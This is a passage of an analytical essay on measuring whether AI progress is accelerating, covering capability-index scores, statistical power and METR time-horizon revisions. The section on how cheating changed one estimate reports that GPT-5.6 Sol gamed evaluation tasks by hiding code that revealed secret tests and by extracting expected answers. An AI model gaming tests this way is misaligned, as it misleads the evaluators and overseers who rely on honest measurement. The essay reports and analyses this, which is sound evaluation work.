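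Larger training runs, another new method or AI's help with research could each explain the missing slowdown, and the scores can't separate them.

### Scores from late 2026

No model in Epoch AI's September data beat Claude Fable 5 after its release on 9 June, so by the start of September the record score was nearly 3 points below the trend line. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and its score of 167 on Epoch AI's page for the model put the record slightly above the line again.

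A larger departure came in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, above what the trend for pre-Astra reasoning models predicted. thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives the score as 173.4 and puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second with 169.8. A small refit between the two readings could explain why 173.4 doesn't round to 174.

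The table compares these scores with the September trend line. November release dates are from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The band is Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for record-setting models, so it is only a rough guide for the three models that didn't set records.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Trend line | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2–164.8 |
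| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9–166.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | 160.0–168.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | 160.5–169.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 167 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 173.4 or 174 | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 169.8 | 167.9 | 164.4–174.0 |

Fable 5.2 is about 5.5 points above the line, or nearly five months ahead of the trend. That gap is two and a half times the largest among the 13 earlier record models. Yet it falls almost exactly at the top of the band, just inside if its score is 173.4 and just outside if it is 174. The band is wide because it includes uncertainty about the earlier scores and the slope, in addition to the usual scatter around the line. If the old trend still holds, about one record model in 20 should land above the band.

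Refitting could account for some of the gap. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported ECI scores of 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5. By September, Epoch AI's table listed them at 161.6 and 162.5. If another refit raised all the leading models by 2 points before November, then after subtracting that increase, Gemini 4 Carbon would be almost exactly on the old line and Fable 5.2 would be 3.5 points above it. Comparing November scores with a trend line from September therefore risks mistaking a change in the index for progress. Refitting the whole line using November's scores for every model is safer.

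The choice of benchmarks could also affect a model's score. Epoch AI gives a model a score once it has results on four benchmarks, and Fable 5.2's results are uneven. According to thezvi, it scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work at the command line, compared with 58.7% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but only 85.6% on ProgramBench, where Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%.

A jump in scores may come from a bigger model, as Todd suggested for Claude Mythos, but Fable 5.2's price offers little support for that explanation. TecAdmin lists it at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says it produces text up to 30% faster. Cheaper chips or a lower profit margin could hide an increase in size, but better algorithms or training seem at least as likely. AI may have helped find those improvements, and scores from Anthropic's unreleased models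 can help test that possibility.

Short intervals can make the recent pace look dramatic. The record rose 10.9 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, or 26 points a year. It rose about as fast in the second half of 2024, gaining 12.7 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and o1 in December, but gained fewer than 5 points in the six months after o1. The 2024 burst was mostly a one-time jump, although the record rose faster after it than in early 2024.

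Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's scores, asks whether the November jump is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb. So far, the evidence for a steeper climb is weak. Adding GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 to the 13 earlier models raises the slope of the fitted line only from 14.2 to about 15.5 points a year. This estimate is rough because it combines scores from different versions of the index.

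Models from other laboratories mildly support the idea of a wider acceleration. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes tests of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and if it is the second of those two, it has overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon. All three companies would then have had a model above the old line within nine days. But Carbon is above the line by no more than the usual scatter, and a refit that raised the top of the scale would have raised all three scores.

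None of the six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, so a record score doesn't establish that a model can do a researcher's job, which a feedback loop depends on. The time horizon can't yet provide a clear independent check on the November models, because METR's longest estimates were already unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities most relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

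Scores over the next few months should help distinguish a jump in scores from faster growth. If Fable 5.2 was an outlier and the old trend continues, the best model in May 2027 should score about 175, so the record would barely move for six months. The best model should score about 180 if the level shift lasts, and about 187 if the pace has doubled. These forecasts start from a score of 173.4 and hold only if the index keeps the same scale.

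## How long a record must be to reveal feedback

A few more months of scores may show whether the November models reflected a jump or a faster pace. It takes much longer to show that the pace keeps rising, as self-sustaining acceleration would require, because a gentle curve looks almost straight over a short period.

### The power calculation

Suppose an index is rising by 15 points a year, and its pace then increases steadily to 30 points a year over the next year. After t years, the index has gained 15t + 7.5t² points, where the quadratic coefficient, 7.5, is half the yearly increase in pace. The best-fitting straight line through that year differs from the curve by 1.25 points at each end and about 0.6 in the middle. The random error in a single score can easily be larger than these differences.

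Let s be the standard deviation of that error. If an observer has n evenly spaced scores over T years, and their errors are independent, the standard errors are approximately

slope: s·√12 / (T·√n)

quadratic coefficient: s·√180 / (T²·√n)

The 12 comes from the variance, T²/12, of evenly spaced dates, and the 180 comes from the variance, T⁴/180, of what remains of t² after fitting a straight line.

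At a fixed number of scores per year, doubling the length of the record divides the error in the slope by 2.8 and the error in the quadratic coefficient by 5.7. Doubling the number of scores per year divides both by only 1.4. A longer record therefore helps far more than extra models in detecting a curve.

The table assumes that s is 1.5 points, 12 scores arrive each year and the observer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the sudden rise, the pace jumps from 15 to 18 points a year, and the observer already knows the old pace exactly. In the smooth rise, the pace increases by 15 points a year every year.

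| Length of record | Error in slope | Error in quadratic coefficient | Chance of detecting the sudden rise | Chance of detecting the smooth rise as a curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.2 | 33 | 11% | 6% |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 5.8 | 52% | 25% |
| 18 months | 0.8 | 2.1 | 96% | 94% |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 1.0 | over 99% | over 99% |

The sudden rise adds only a fifth to the old pace, yet it is easier to detect in the first year than a curve that doubles the pace. A sudden doubling from 15 to 30 would be easier still, with a 94% chance of detection after six months.

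The smooth rise averages 22.5 points a year over that first year, five standard errors above the old pace. The observer would be confident that progress had become faster but couldn't tell whether it was still speeding up. Anthropic's second acceleration seems to have begun in late 2025, so its scores were in roughly this position in November 2026.

For an 80% chance of detection, the quadratic coefficient must be about 2.8 times its standard error. The smooth rise reaches that level after 16 months. The milder feedback path (k = 0.02) in the earlier comparison of three causes would take about 20 months, and a path with half that feedback strength would take about 30 months.

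These figures are for telling a curve from a single straight line. Telling it from one change of slope takes a longer record, because two straight lines can follow a curve closely. If the lines meet in the middle of the record, their typical distance from a quadratic curve is a quarter that of a single line. The record must then be about 1.7 times as long, or nearly two and a half years instead of 16 months. By then the pace in the example would have risen from 15 to about 50 points a year. This explains why several curves predicted scores almost as well as separate straight lines in Epoch AI's comparison.

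### Do real scores have this much noise?

The assumed noise is close to that of the ECI. The 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 scatter around Epoch AI's trend line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. That is less than the assumed 1.5, but the records arrived about 7.5 times a year instead of the assumed 12, and the two differences almost exactly cancel out.

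Fitting a quadratic curve to those 13 scores gives a coefficient of 1.3, with a standard error of 1.2 and a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 4.1. If the errors are independent, this rules out a coefficient of 7.5. The interval includes both zero and about 2, the coefficient that the milder feedback path would have at this average pace. Twenty-one months of public records are therefore compatible both with no feedback and with feedback strong enough to matter a great deal within a few years.

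Assuming that the errors are independent is probably too optimistic, because models from the same laboratory share data and training methods, and a misjudged benchmark can move the scores of all the leading models together. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, the standard errors grow by a factor of about 1.7, and the record needed lengthens from 16 months to 20.

Successive record models show almost no such correlation, but some errors would not appear in the scatter. If the statistical fit stretched the scale above GPT-5 by 10%, every later model would still lie close to a line, but that line would be 10% too steep. Epoch AI's published intervals may reflect such shared errors. They imply a typical error of about 1.5 points for the record models, which is more than the scatter around the line, even though the scatter should also include real differences between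 models. The intervals also widen towards the end of the record, from about 3.6 points for GPT-5 Pro to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5.

The choice of benchmarks is another shared source of error. Ho and colleagues refitted their index 100 times with random selections of benchmarks. In 95% of the fits, the estimated pace was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, or within about 20% of the middle value. The formula for independent errors leaves out most of this variation, because it gives an uncertainty of only a few percent after two years.

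Using only record-setting models adds a further bias, because a model is more likely to set a record if its error is positive. The bias grows with the number of competitors. Among three equally capable models whose scores have a random error of 1.5 points, the best score is on average 1.3 points too high. Among ten, it is 2.3 points too high. If the number of laboratories at the frontier grows from three to ten, the record can therefore rise by about a point even if the models don't improve. Filling the gaps between records with daily values doesn't help, since those values contain no new measurements.

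### A test on artificial data

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their index could reveal an acceleration. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year until a date they chose, such as the start of 2027, and then rose faster. Benchmark difficulty kept rising at the original rate. A typical set-up had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores near 0% or 100%.

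They then treated the true capabilities as unknown and estimated them from the benchmark scores alone. They fitted two straight lines through the leading models' estimated capabilities, letting the fit choose the date of the break. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two lines' slopes exceeded a set threshold.

When all models accelerated and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The method needed about as long to detect an eightfold speed-up as a twofold one.

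The example noise in Ho and colleagues' set-up, 0.05 units, is realistic, at about 1.2 ECI points. But the short delay came with many false alarms. When they generated data with no acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. These false alarms may explain why the size of the acceleration hardly mattered, since a test that often reports acceleration by chance will also report it early when the real change is small.

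A false-alarm rate of 38% makes a detection weak evidence. If someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the test never misses a real doubling, a detection should raise their estimate to only 40%. With a false-alarm rate of 14%, it would rise to 64%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggest that methods designed for repeated testing could do better.

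On real data, the method put the break in April 2024, the same month that Epoch AI's breakpoint search found. The slope ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 for a detection. Including sparser data from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024. Because the result is so close to the threshold, the ratio is more informative than whether it counts as a detection.

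Ho and colleagues tested only for a sudden change of slope, so their detection delay of two to three months can't be used to estimate how soon anyone could detect a pace that keeps rising.

### The cost of searching for the break

A break date chosen from the data needs stronger evidence than one chosen in advance. If an analyst tests one date with a 5% chance of a false alarm, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, when she tests ten dates independently and reports the strongest result.

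Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates in its breakpoint search, but neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the search amounts to far fewer than 5,000 independent tests. Even ten independent tests, though, would raise the significance threshold from 2.0 standard errors to 2.8. The record after the break would then have to be about a fifth longer to give the same chance of detecting a given change of slope.

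Inferring a break near the end of a record is especially risky. With three monthly scores after the break and the same noise as before, a slope fitted to those scores alone has an error of about 12 points a year. An unchanged pace of 15 points a year would then look like 30 or more at least one time in ten.

An analyst can reduce this error by requiring the new line to start where the old one ends. But with this constraint, a one-time jump in scores looks like faster progress, as may have happened with the jump in September 2024. If scores jump by 3 points and then rise at the old rate of 15 points a year, a line fitted to three monthly scores would have a slope of about 30 points a year.

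One remedy is to fix the break date before looking at the scores, for example by using the month a laboratory gave its researchers a new coding agent, plus a stated delay. Another is to generate many artificial records that contain no break, search each in the same way, and count how often a ratio as large as the real one appears. The artificial records need realistic shared errors, or the test will be too easy to pass.

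### When the tests run out

A longer record helps only if the tests can still measure the newest models precisely. A task is most informative when a model succeeds about half the time. In the logistic formula behind both the ECI and the time horizon, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. An attempt with a 99% chance therefore gives about one twenty-fifth as much information as an attempt with a 50% chance. As models approach the top of a test, the measurement error s grows. This happens at the end of the record, where a curve would otherwise become distinguishable from a straight line.

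In January 2026, METR enlarged its time-horizon suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks, a METR progress report described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). Only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

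With so few long tasks, results on very short ones can influence the estimate for a strong model. In March, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon after changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The horizon fell to 9 hours, although the altered results were better than the real ones. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length, and there are no tasks beyond 30 hours to correct it.

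Other reasonable choices also had large effects. Leaving out the tasks published online cut the model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks, which Anthropic says it did not train on. Giving every model the same slope produced a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, and this version best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. All these values are within the original confidence interval.

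Errors in the human times create a bias that matters more for acceleration. METR estimates that 80% of its expert guesses are within a factor of four of the true task length. The tasks that appear longest are probably those whose lengths METR has overestimated the most. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. An uncorrected record would therefore bend upwards at the end even if ability had grown steadily. The correction is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

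METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that month. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so the mistake had made progress look slightly faster than it was.

### How cheating changed one estimate

The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends mainly on what counts as success. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed a task's secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer.

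| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. That gap equals a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. A single point this uncertain could make the recent trend look flat or explosive.

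Counting cheating as failure is sensible because the model didn't do the task as intended, but it may understate what the model could have done without cheating, by an amount that can vary between models. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. An acceleration could therefore be hidden if newer models cheat more, and better instructions could make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't.

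METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models from benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge the risk from one model, but the conclusion can't be evidence about the trend, because the method assumes the trend has continued.

### Revisions to the trend

When METR enlarged its suite in January, the estimated pace of progress changed as well. The next table compares the two versions.

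| | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Old models scored lower on the new suite and recent models scored higher, so the line between them became steeper. The number of doublings per year since 2023 rose by about a quarter, although the models had not changed. That is more than the sudden rise from 15 to 18 points in the power calculation. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, so the pace since 2024 went from 1.8 to 2.2 times the long-run average.

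METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to chance differences between runs, and a smaller part to new testing software. It considers the new suite better but thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The two trends also cover somewhat different models, because METR retested only 14 of the original 33.

The doubling time is much less sensitive to errors in human timing. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. Including failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

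The two results are compatible. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, and the trend on a log scale moves up without becoming steeper. An error that varies with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler identifies one that can't be tested with the public data. METR may have assigned more skilled people to harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short compared with the rest. The horizon would then appear to grow more slowly than it did.

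A stable doubling time is less informative about feedback than it seems, because it is an average over several years, and a curve can have the same average slope as a straight line. To test for feedback, a reanalysis would have to report how much the curvature changes between versions.

### The November suite

The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues raise the suite's ceiling. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the power calculation shows that a good exponential fit over about a year is weak evidence against mild feedback.

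The lengths of the added tasks are again estimates. Timing people on work that lasts weeks is expensive, and errors in those times could put a bend exactly where the new tasks begin. Whenever a suite gains longer tasks, Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons to show whether the added tasks are as much harder for AI as their human times imply.

METR can also extend the record backwards by running older models on new tasks, which would avoid waiting another year or two for a comparable series. But laboratories withdraw old models, which is one reason METR couldn't retest more of them in January. Many older models would also fail nearly all the long tasks, so their scores would be of little use for measuring the pace of progress.

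## Whether AI research skills are improving first

A feedback loop may take years to show up in an overall index, but comparing skills could give an earlier sign. If AI is speeding up its own development, the skills that AI research uses most, such as optimizing training code, might improve faster than skills such as negotiating a contract or managing a team.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capability, the ability to improve AI algorithms, from broad capability, the ability to do other economically valuable work. In their model, only narrow capability affects the pace of AI research, so a system could greatly speed up AI development while remaining poor at legal work or management.

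As before, A is algorithmic efficiency and each effect is an elasticity. The condition for efficiency to keep accelerating is also the same, except that the AI loop now runs through narrow capability alone. Broad capability accelerates only if the total is still above 1 after adding one more term:

(direct effect of A on discovery) + (narrow loop) + (percentage change in the effect of A on broad capability when A rises by 1%) > 1

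The extra term is negative if each further improvement in algorithms helps broad skills less. In the earlier example, the direct effect of 0.4 and the loop's 0.7 add up to 1.1. Suppose each 1% rise in A weakens its effect on broad capability by 0.2%. The total for broad capability is then 0.9, so broad progress slows while efficiency accelerates. If A's effect on narrow capability stays constant, then after ten doublings of efficiency, narrow skills would be improving at twice their original percentage rate and broad skills at half theirs.

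Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could happen if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while a shortage of data holds back other skills. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (also published as *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*), Reed (2026) defends a stronger version of the data argument. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. Learning more from each example wouldn't help where the data doesn't exist. He also doubts that simulations could fill the gap, partly because automated researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand.

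The gap might not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. They also say that their clean division between the two kinds of capability is a strong simplification.

A rising percentage rate of progress in narrow skills is a more informative sign of a loop than a gap between narrow and broad skills, which is not evidence of a loop by itself. If the sum in the example were exactly 1, narrow skills would improve at a constant percentage rate while progress in broad skills slowed, so the gap would open without self-sustaining acceleration.

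### Why reasoning training predicts the same lead

Much of AI research consists of work that computers can check. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* lists research tasks such as finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces, and treats much of this work as software engineering. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to the kind of mathematics AI already excels at, where persistence uncovers many easy gains.

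AI research may be unusually easy to automate, but progress in automating it may also be unusually hard to interpret. Reasoning training works best when software can mark an answer right or wrong, because the model then gets a clear reward over thousands of attempts. Software can check that a program runs twice as fast and still passes its tests, but the value of a research topic may not be clear for a year. Reasoning training would therefore improve models faster at the checkable parts of AI research, even if AI contributed nothing to its own development.

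The gains of 2025 fit this explanation. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe striking progress in areas where answers are easy to verify, mostly without larger training runs. In less than a year, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath and from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields. Few of those fields have much to do with AI research, so usefulness for AI research can't explain the rise on Humanity's Last Exam.

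At least one sceptic who expected no intelligence explosion predicted a narrow lead in advance. *A Bear Case*, written before GPT-5 was released, predicted that reasoning training would not generalise meaningfully beyond areas where results are easy to verify, and would not start a self-improvement loop in "soft" areas. Someone who expects a narrow intelligence explosion would predict much the same pattern of scores.

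Epoch AI cautions that progress may have accelerated less on tasks with harder-to-check answers than on the programming and mathematics it measured, which laboratories have deliberately targeted. The measurements of Anthropic's more recent acceleration have the same limitation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to "well specified tasks". Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's index could exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify.

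### Tests of research engineering

Several benchmarks test AI research skills directly. METR's RE-Bench scores people and models on the same open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. OpenAI's MLE-bench uses past data-science competitions from Kaggle, and its PaperBench uses a detailed rubric to grade models' attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers. CORE-Bench is less demanding because the model receives a paper's code and data and only has to rerun the code and confirm the results. According to Anthropic, success on CORE-Bench rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

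All four tests have scoring rules fixed in advance. They cover the part of AI research that reasoning training should improve most, so even very fast progress on them can't distinguish between the two explanations.

AI's research skills are also uneven. In the spring 2026 safety reports for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, Cunningham and colleagues found that models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but seldom solved complex debugging problems. Debugging is important to AI research and a fix is often easy to confirm, so neither usefulness nor ease of checking fully explains why it lagged. One possible reason is that someone tracing a bug in a large training run gets few hints along the way, whereas someone optimising a program can see at once that a change made it 5% faster.

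### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same assignment, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

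The 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, as Anthropic notes. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code that trains large commercial models, so Claude would not speed up real training by the same factor. Anthropic considers the comparisons between models, and between models and people, more informative than the size of any one speed-up.

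Speed-ups also multiply, which makes later gains look more dramatic. If each useful change makes the code 1.5 times as fast, a threefold speed-up takes about three changes and a 52-fold speed-up about ten. Going from three useful changes to ten in eleven months is impressive, but it sounds less dramatic than going from a threefold speed-up to a 52-fold one. Results from only two dates also can't show whether progress sped up between them.

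Results on the task show rapid improvement in a skill that a feedback loop needs. In the model of narrow and broad capabilities, they are evidence about how fast narrow capability is rising. They don't measure how much a gain in this skill speeds up Anthropic's discovery of better algorithms.

Another Anthropic experiment shows how much results can depend on the scoring rule. Researchers gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000.

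The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. This turned an open question into the task of maximising a score, and the agents were much better at raising the score than at finding something that worked elsewhere. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### Research judgement

Choosing what to try next is useful for AI research and hard to check, so the verifiability problem affects it less. Anthropic tested this skill on 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. Each model saw only the work before the detour and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the tested model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these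 comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a 64% score doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

The improvement between models is more useful evidence, but it is small for a test of this size. If the two results were independent, the 13-point difference would be just over two standard errors. Both models were tested on the same moments, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The judge is a bigger worry, because it is a Claude model and may favor suggestions that resemble its own.

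Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code succeeds without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model again judges success, and changes in what people ask for can affect the rate.

These two records make it less likely that AI research skills are improving only on automatically graded tasks. To learn whether research judgement is improving faster than other kinds, Anthropic would still need to run a similar test on, say, editorial or medical decisions, with the same models and the same kind of judge.

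A company's own risk thresholds are a poor way to compare how fast different AI skills are improving. In November 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released externally to do so (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, fell short of that threshold but met the Critical one for cybersecurity. These results don't show that AI research skills are behind hacking skills, because OpenAI sets the thresholds separately according to risk.

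### OpenAI's internal research tasks

The records so far come mostly from tests with a clear goal. OpenAI has published figures on everyday research tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam takes these figures as evidence that real AI research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest.

OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours. Naam infers from benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long as the 15 minutes based on OpenAI's figures.

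Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ. One important difference is that METR describes its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours, while OpenAI's researchers already know their own code. If a researcher who knows the code works four times as fast as a newcomer, a 15-minute task at OpenAI would be a one-hour task on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 16-fold to fourfold. People may also step in to save time when the model would eventually have succeeded, which would lower the measured rate of unaided success.

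The gap is still a good reason to doubt that an AI with a benchmark horizon of several hours can do several hours of real research unaided. An early version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also found much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks. But AI can be much worse at one skill than another and still improve at it just as fast, or faster.

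The evidence on the rate of improvement is thin. Naam writes that July's results were similar to the seven-month average, which suggests a flat trend. If the horizon had been doubling every four months and each month contributed equally, July's value should have been about 1.7 times the average, or 25 minutes instead of 15. A difference that large should be visible in a large sample.

But the months probably didn't contribute equally, because OpenAI's internal use of AI was growing quickly. If the number of tasks doubled every month, more than half of them would come from July, and July's horizon would be only about 18% above the average even if the horizon had doubled steadily every four months. As the models improved, researchers may also have given them harder tasks of the same length, which could hide progress. The record doesn't support an acceleration in research work, but it can't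 establish that progress had stopped. Monthly results on a fixed set of tasks would be much stronger evidence.

### Trends in other domains

METR's July 2025 comparison of time horizons across domains is a useful baseline because AI's contribution to research was still small or uncertain at the time. METR reanalysed nine existing benchmarks and added data on Tesla's self-driving software.

Horizons were doubling about every three months for contest mathematics and about every 20 months for self-driving. For METR's own software and research tasks, they had doubled about every four months since 2024. On tests of computer use, in which a model operates websites or desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but were growing at similar rates. METR suggests that poor tools may explain some of the shortfall, since OSWorld, the paper that introduced one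 such test, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

Contest mathematics is easy to check but less useful for AI research than writing software. The slightly faster growth in contest mathematics is what one would expect if ease of checking mattered more than usefulness for research. However, the trends are noisy, and METR had to estimate how long many of the tasks take humans. People also tend to design benchmarks for areas where they expect progress soon, so the sample may leave out skills that were barely improving.

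Software was already far ahead of self-driving in mid-2025. A feedback loop should change that lead, so a similar lead in 2026 would not be evidence of one.

Computer use could be a good comparison skill because a program can often check whether a task succeeded, and much of the work, such as filling in forms, has little to do with AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra a score of 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Results from two models can't show whether progress is speeding up, because there is no earlier rate to compare with.

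There are fewer good records of hard-to-check work outside AI research. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin cites AI's continuing struggle to run a business as one of his main pieces of evidence. Profit is easy to measure, but it comes slowly and depends on luck, so it provides few clear rewards for training.

### A sharper test

The next table sorts the main records by the two properties that matter. The judgements of usefulness are rough, and the last column mixes units that can't be converted into one another.

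| Skill | Easy to check? | Useful for AI research? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Yes | Very | 3-fold to 52-fold speed-up in 11 months |
| Reproducing published results | Yes | Very | About 20% to saturation in 15 months |
| Contest mathematics | Yes | Somewhat | Horizon doubled every 3 months or so up to mid-2025 |
| Computer use | Mostly | Somewhat | 65.7% to 72.6% between two models |
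| Choosing the next research step | No | Very | 51% to 64% in 5 months |
| Self-driving | Only slowly | Hardly | Horizon doubled every 20 months or so up to mid-2025 |

A good test would compare skills that are equally easy to check but not equally useful for AI research. Comparing the first row with the last would mix up these two properties. Evaluators could compare optimising training code with optimising video-compression code, or reproducing machine-learning papers with reproducing economics papers. A program can confirm that a cyberattack works, so a series such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber trend could serve as a comparison for debugging training software.

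The evaluators would then compute a slope ratio for each skill, using the same break date. If the rate of progress after that date doubles for training code and rises by half for video-compression code, the slope ratios are 2 and 1.5, so the ratio for training code is a third higher. Reasoning training, extra compute and larger budgets should affect both kinds of code about equally, so the difference needs another explanation.

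METR's 2025 comparison is close to this design, but it didn't match skills by ease of checking, and it ended before Anthropic's second acceleration. Epoch AI's fits showed no acceleration on WeirdML, though one would probably have gone undetected. Neither result replaces a matched comparison over 2026.

Even a clear excess would not prove that a feedback loop exists. Laboratories want models that are good at AI research, so people could produce the excess by building more training exercises for those skills. A laboratory could check for this in its training data records. Comparing laboratories would also help, since an excess caused by feedback should be larger at those that rely more on AI.

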